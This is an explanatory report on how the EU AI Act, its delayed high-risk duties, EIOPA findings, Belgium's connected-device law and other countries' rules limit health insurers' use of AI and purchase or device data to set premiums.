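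The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices give the example of an insurer that obtains applicants' spending information from a bank, although this information is irrelevant to their eligibility for life insurance, and uses an AI system to recommend refusals or higher premiums based on it. A health insurer that uses purchase records could argue that groceries are relevant to health. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and no court appears to have decided how closely a purchase must relate to health before an insurer may use it to set premiums.

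### Which insurance models count as high-risk

In May 2026 the European Commission issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to Lehtmets (2026), in *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers*, the draft covers what counts as risk assessment and pricing, how to treat products such as long-term care insurance, and what happens to systems already in service. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association, says the guidelines will decide whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act. Lehtmets notes, however, that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

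The high-risk rules for credit scoring exempt fraud detection, but *High-risk AI in financial services*, a note by the law firm William Fry, explains that the rules for health insurance do not. Under the draft, an insurer therefore cannot take a pricing model out of the high-risk category by adding a fraud check to it.

Other uses of a prediction may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The Act's wording does not mention advertising or outreach, so a tool that only chooses who sees an advertisement is probably not high-risk. A price set for a whole workforce might also fall outside the category, which covers assessments of individuals, though that argument is weaker if the vendor scores each worker first. A price table that staff wrote by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

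### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for insurance models to 2 December 2027. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. EU lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

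In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that the delay could lead to higher premiums "based on predicted health status" without customers' knowledge or consent. His concern about knowledge is fair, because customers will wait 16 months longer for the right to be told. But the postponed duties would not have banned such premiums, and the GDPR and national bans on health-based pricing still apply.

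The insurance industry wanted more than a delay. Insurance Europe's lobbying paper *Digital omnibus* argued that the fundamental-rights assessment duplicated one under the GDPR and unfairly singled out banks and insurers. Lawmakers kept the assessment but let companies reuse parts of their GDPR paperwork. The Dutch Association of Insurers' *AI Act Omnibus gives insurers extra preparation time for high-risk AI* therefore describes the change to members as "postponement, not cancellation".

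The delay could affect some models even after it ends, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use on the start date unless their design later changes significantly. An insurer that introduces a pricing model in November 2027 might therefore avoid duties that would apply to an identical model introduced a month later.

### What the European supervisor has found

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision in the EU, reviewed motor and health insurance in 2019 and found that 31% of firms were using AI or machine learning. The law firm CMS also cites that figure in its note *EIOPA*. In a 2024 report, EIOPA put the share at 50% in non-life insurance and 24% in life insurance.

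EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covered 347 insurers in 25 countries. It found that 65% had implemented generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as analysing documents, and 36% involved customers.

None of these figures measures how many health insurers use behavioural data to set prices. An insurer can use generative AI to summarise claims, for example, without changing anyone's premium. The surveys also covered different firms and technologies, so their results do not form a trend. In remarks published in April, EIOPA (2026) described car insurance policies that set a driver's premium from real-time data as "no longer a niche product" and said that new data sources create risks particular to insurance.

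EIOPA has also issued an opinion on how insurers should govern AI that is not high-risk. According to the consultancy iason, EIOPA interprets existing insurance law in the opinion and asks firms to manage problems such as biased data and opaque models in proportion to the risk. The opinion could therefore affect marketing tools that the AI Act's high-risk duties do not cover.

### Belgium's limit on data from connected devices

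Belgium has the clearest restriction on a type of behavioural data. Its parliament adopted the law in October 2020, and the official gazette published it in January 2021. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Texte adopté en deuxième lecture* (2020) covers individual life insurance and private sickness insurance. An insurer may not refuse applicants or charge them more because they decline to buy or use a connected device that collects data about their lifestyle or health. It also may not vary acceptance, price or the extent of cover based on whether they share the device's data or on its own use of those data.

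The law forbids discounts as well as surcharges. Under a ban on surcharges alone, insurers could still have penalised customers who refused to share their data by giving discounts to those who did. In the committee debate, the Christian Democrat Leen Dierick objected that banning discounts would hurt healthy customers who were happy to share their data (Reuter, 2020, *Rapport de la première lecture*).

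Dierick also asked for evidence that Belgian insurers were misusing such data. Christophe Lacroix, one of the bill's sponsors, could point only to a car insurance policy that charged young drivers according to how they drove. Melissa Depraetere, another member, cited a 2019 report in which the Dutch financial markets regulator noted a sharp rise in the use of data from health apps and credit cards. She argued that it would be naive to think Belgium was immune. Parliament was thus acting mainly on a risk it expected, based on examples from other countries and other kinds of insurance.

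Members also disagreed about how far people are responsible for their own health. Anneleen Van Bossuyt of the Flemish nationalist N-VA argued that healthy people should not always pay more because others neglect their health. Lacroix replied that health depends largely on genes and on social and economic circumstances. At the second reading, he added that poorer people often cannot afford healthy food or regular sport (Freilich, 2020, *Rapport de la deuxième lecture*).

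The original bill would also have banned insurers from processing the data. The sponsors dropped that clause because the GDPR already forbids processing health data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Fruy (2020) explains in *Une santé déconnectée des assureurs* that the law is therefore a restriction rather than a general ban. With consent, a Belgian insurer may still hold a customer's step counts, as long as they do not affect acceptance, price or cover. The law does not mention gifts or vouchers, so insurers may still be able to offer rewards outside the premium.

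The law does not define "connected object". Fruy notes that the parliamentary papers refer to a French definition, under which a connected object can send or receive information over a network in addition to performing its main function. A smart scale fits this definition, but it is less clear whether a phone does, since communicating is its main function. It is also unclear whether an insurer may base prices on a heart condition that a doctor diagnosed with the help of a smartwatch. Michael Freilich of the N-VA proposed deleting the words that create this doubt, but they remain in the final text.

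Belgium's ban on insurers' use of data from connected devices does not cover loyalty cards, so it does not stop them from pricing on supermarket purchases. A broader rule still applies. According to Lexgo's *Should health and life insurers use the data collected by health-related apps*, any difference in acceptance, price or cover must have an objective justification and a legitimate purpose, and the insurer's method must be appropriate and necessary. An insurer might meet this test by showing that purchases predict costs, but it would also have to explain why it needed purchase data when it could ask about the applicant's health. The ban is easy to understand but narrow, so an insurer that can't use device data can look for another source that reveals much the same thing.

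### What insurers elsewhere may do with a purchase record

The table compares the rules for a health insurer that holds a record of someone's supermarket purchases.

| Country and type of cover | Can the record change the premium? | What the insurer might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, basic cover | No | Target advertising; assess applicants for supplementary cover |
| Australia, private cover | No | Target advertising; offer rewards outside the premium |
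| South Africa, medical schemes | No | Use the record in a separate reward programme |
| United Kingdom, private cover | Possibly | Price or refuse, within privacy and equality law |
| Belgium, private cover | Possibly, with objective justification | Target advertising |

In the Netherlands and the other EU country in the table, an insurer must also comply with the GDPR to use the record for any of these purposes.

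Australians have public health insurance, and many also buy private cover for hospital treatment or services such as dental care. The Private Health Insurance Act 2007 bars insurers from discriminating according to a person's health, past claims or any other characteristic likely to increase their need for treatment, and gives occupation and leisure pursuits as examples. This wording would prohibit a surcharge for someone who buys cigarettes or climbing equipment, without lawmakers having to predict which records insurers might acquire. Premiums can still differ in a few permitted ways, such as a surcharge for people who first take out hospital cover after the age of 30. Some insurers also compete for healthy customers by giving loyalty points or gift cards to members who track their exercise.

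South African medical schemes, the non-profit funds that pay for private healthcare, must base contributions only on income and family size. They may impose waiting periods and penalise people who join late in life, but they cannot charge more for poor health. The detailed shopping records that Discovery can hold through Vitality therefore cannot affect medical scheme contributions, although Discovery's life insurance business may reward the same purchases.

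South Africa also has no risk adjustment between medical schemes, which makes selection more valuable there than in the Netherlands or Australia. Schemes cannot distribute profits, but healthier members help them offer lower contributions, and administrators earn more in fees as their schemes grow.

The United Kingdom has no community rating for private medical insurance. Insurers may consider age, address and medical history, and often exclude existing illnesses. Insurance law does not specifically forbid using purchase records to set prices. The main limits come from equality law and the UK GDPR. Equality law allows insurers to offer disabled people worse terms only if those terms are reasonable and based on relevant, reliable information. The UK GDPR lets insurers process some health data without consent when this is necessary for underwriting and serves a substantial public interest.

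In 2025 Parliament relaxed the UK's rules on automated decisions but kept stricter limits on those that use health data, so it matters more in Britain whether a shopping record counts as health data. If a private insurer refuses someone, they can still use the National Health Service, though they may wait longer or have less choice of hospital. Refusal is therefore usually less serious for them than for an American with no other cover.

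### Little evidence of enforcement

No European regulator appears to have publicly penalised a health insurer for setting premiums with purchased behavioural data. The court rulings against Helsana and Generali concerned tracking programmes, not purchased data. No reported court case appears to have applied Belgium's law on connected devices. Authorities cannot yet enforce the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They can already fine companies for social scoring, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

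The lack of cases may partly reflect a lack of investigation. During the Belgian debate, Depraetere reported asking the economy minister whether insurers there used data from health apps. According to Reuter, the minister replied that he did not know because his department had not yet looked into it.
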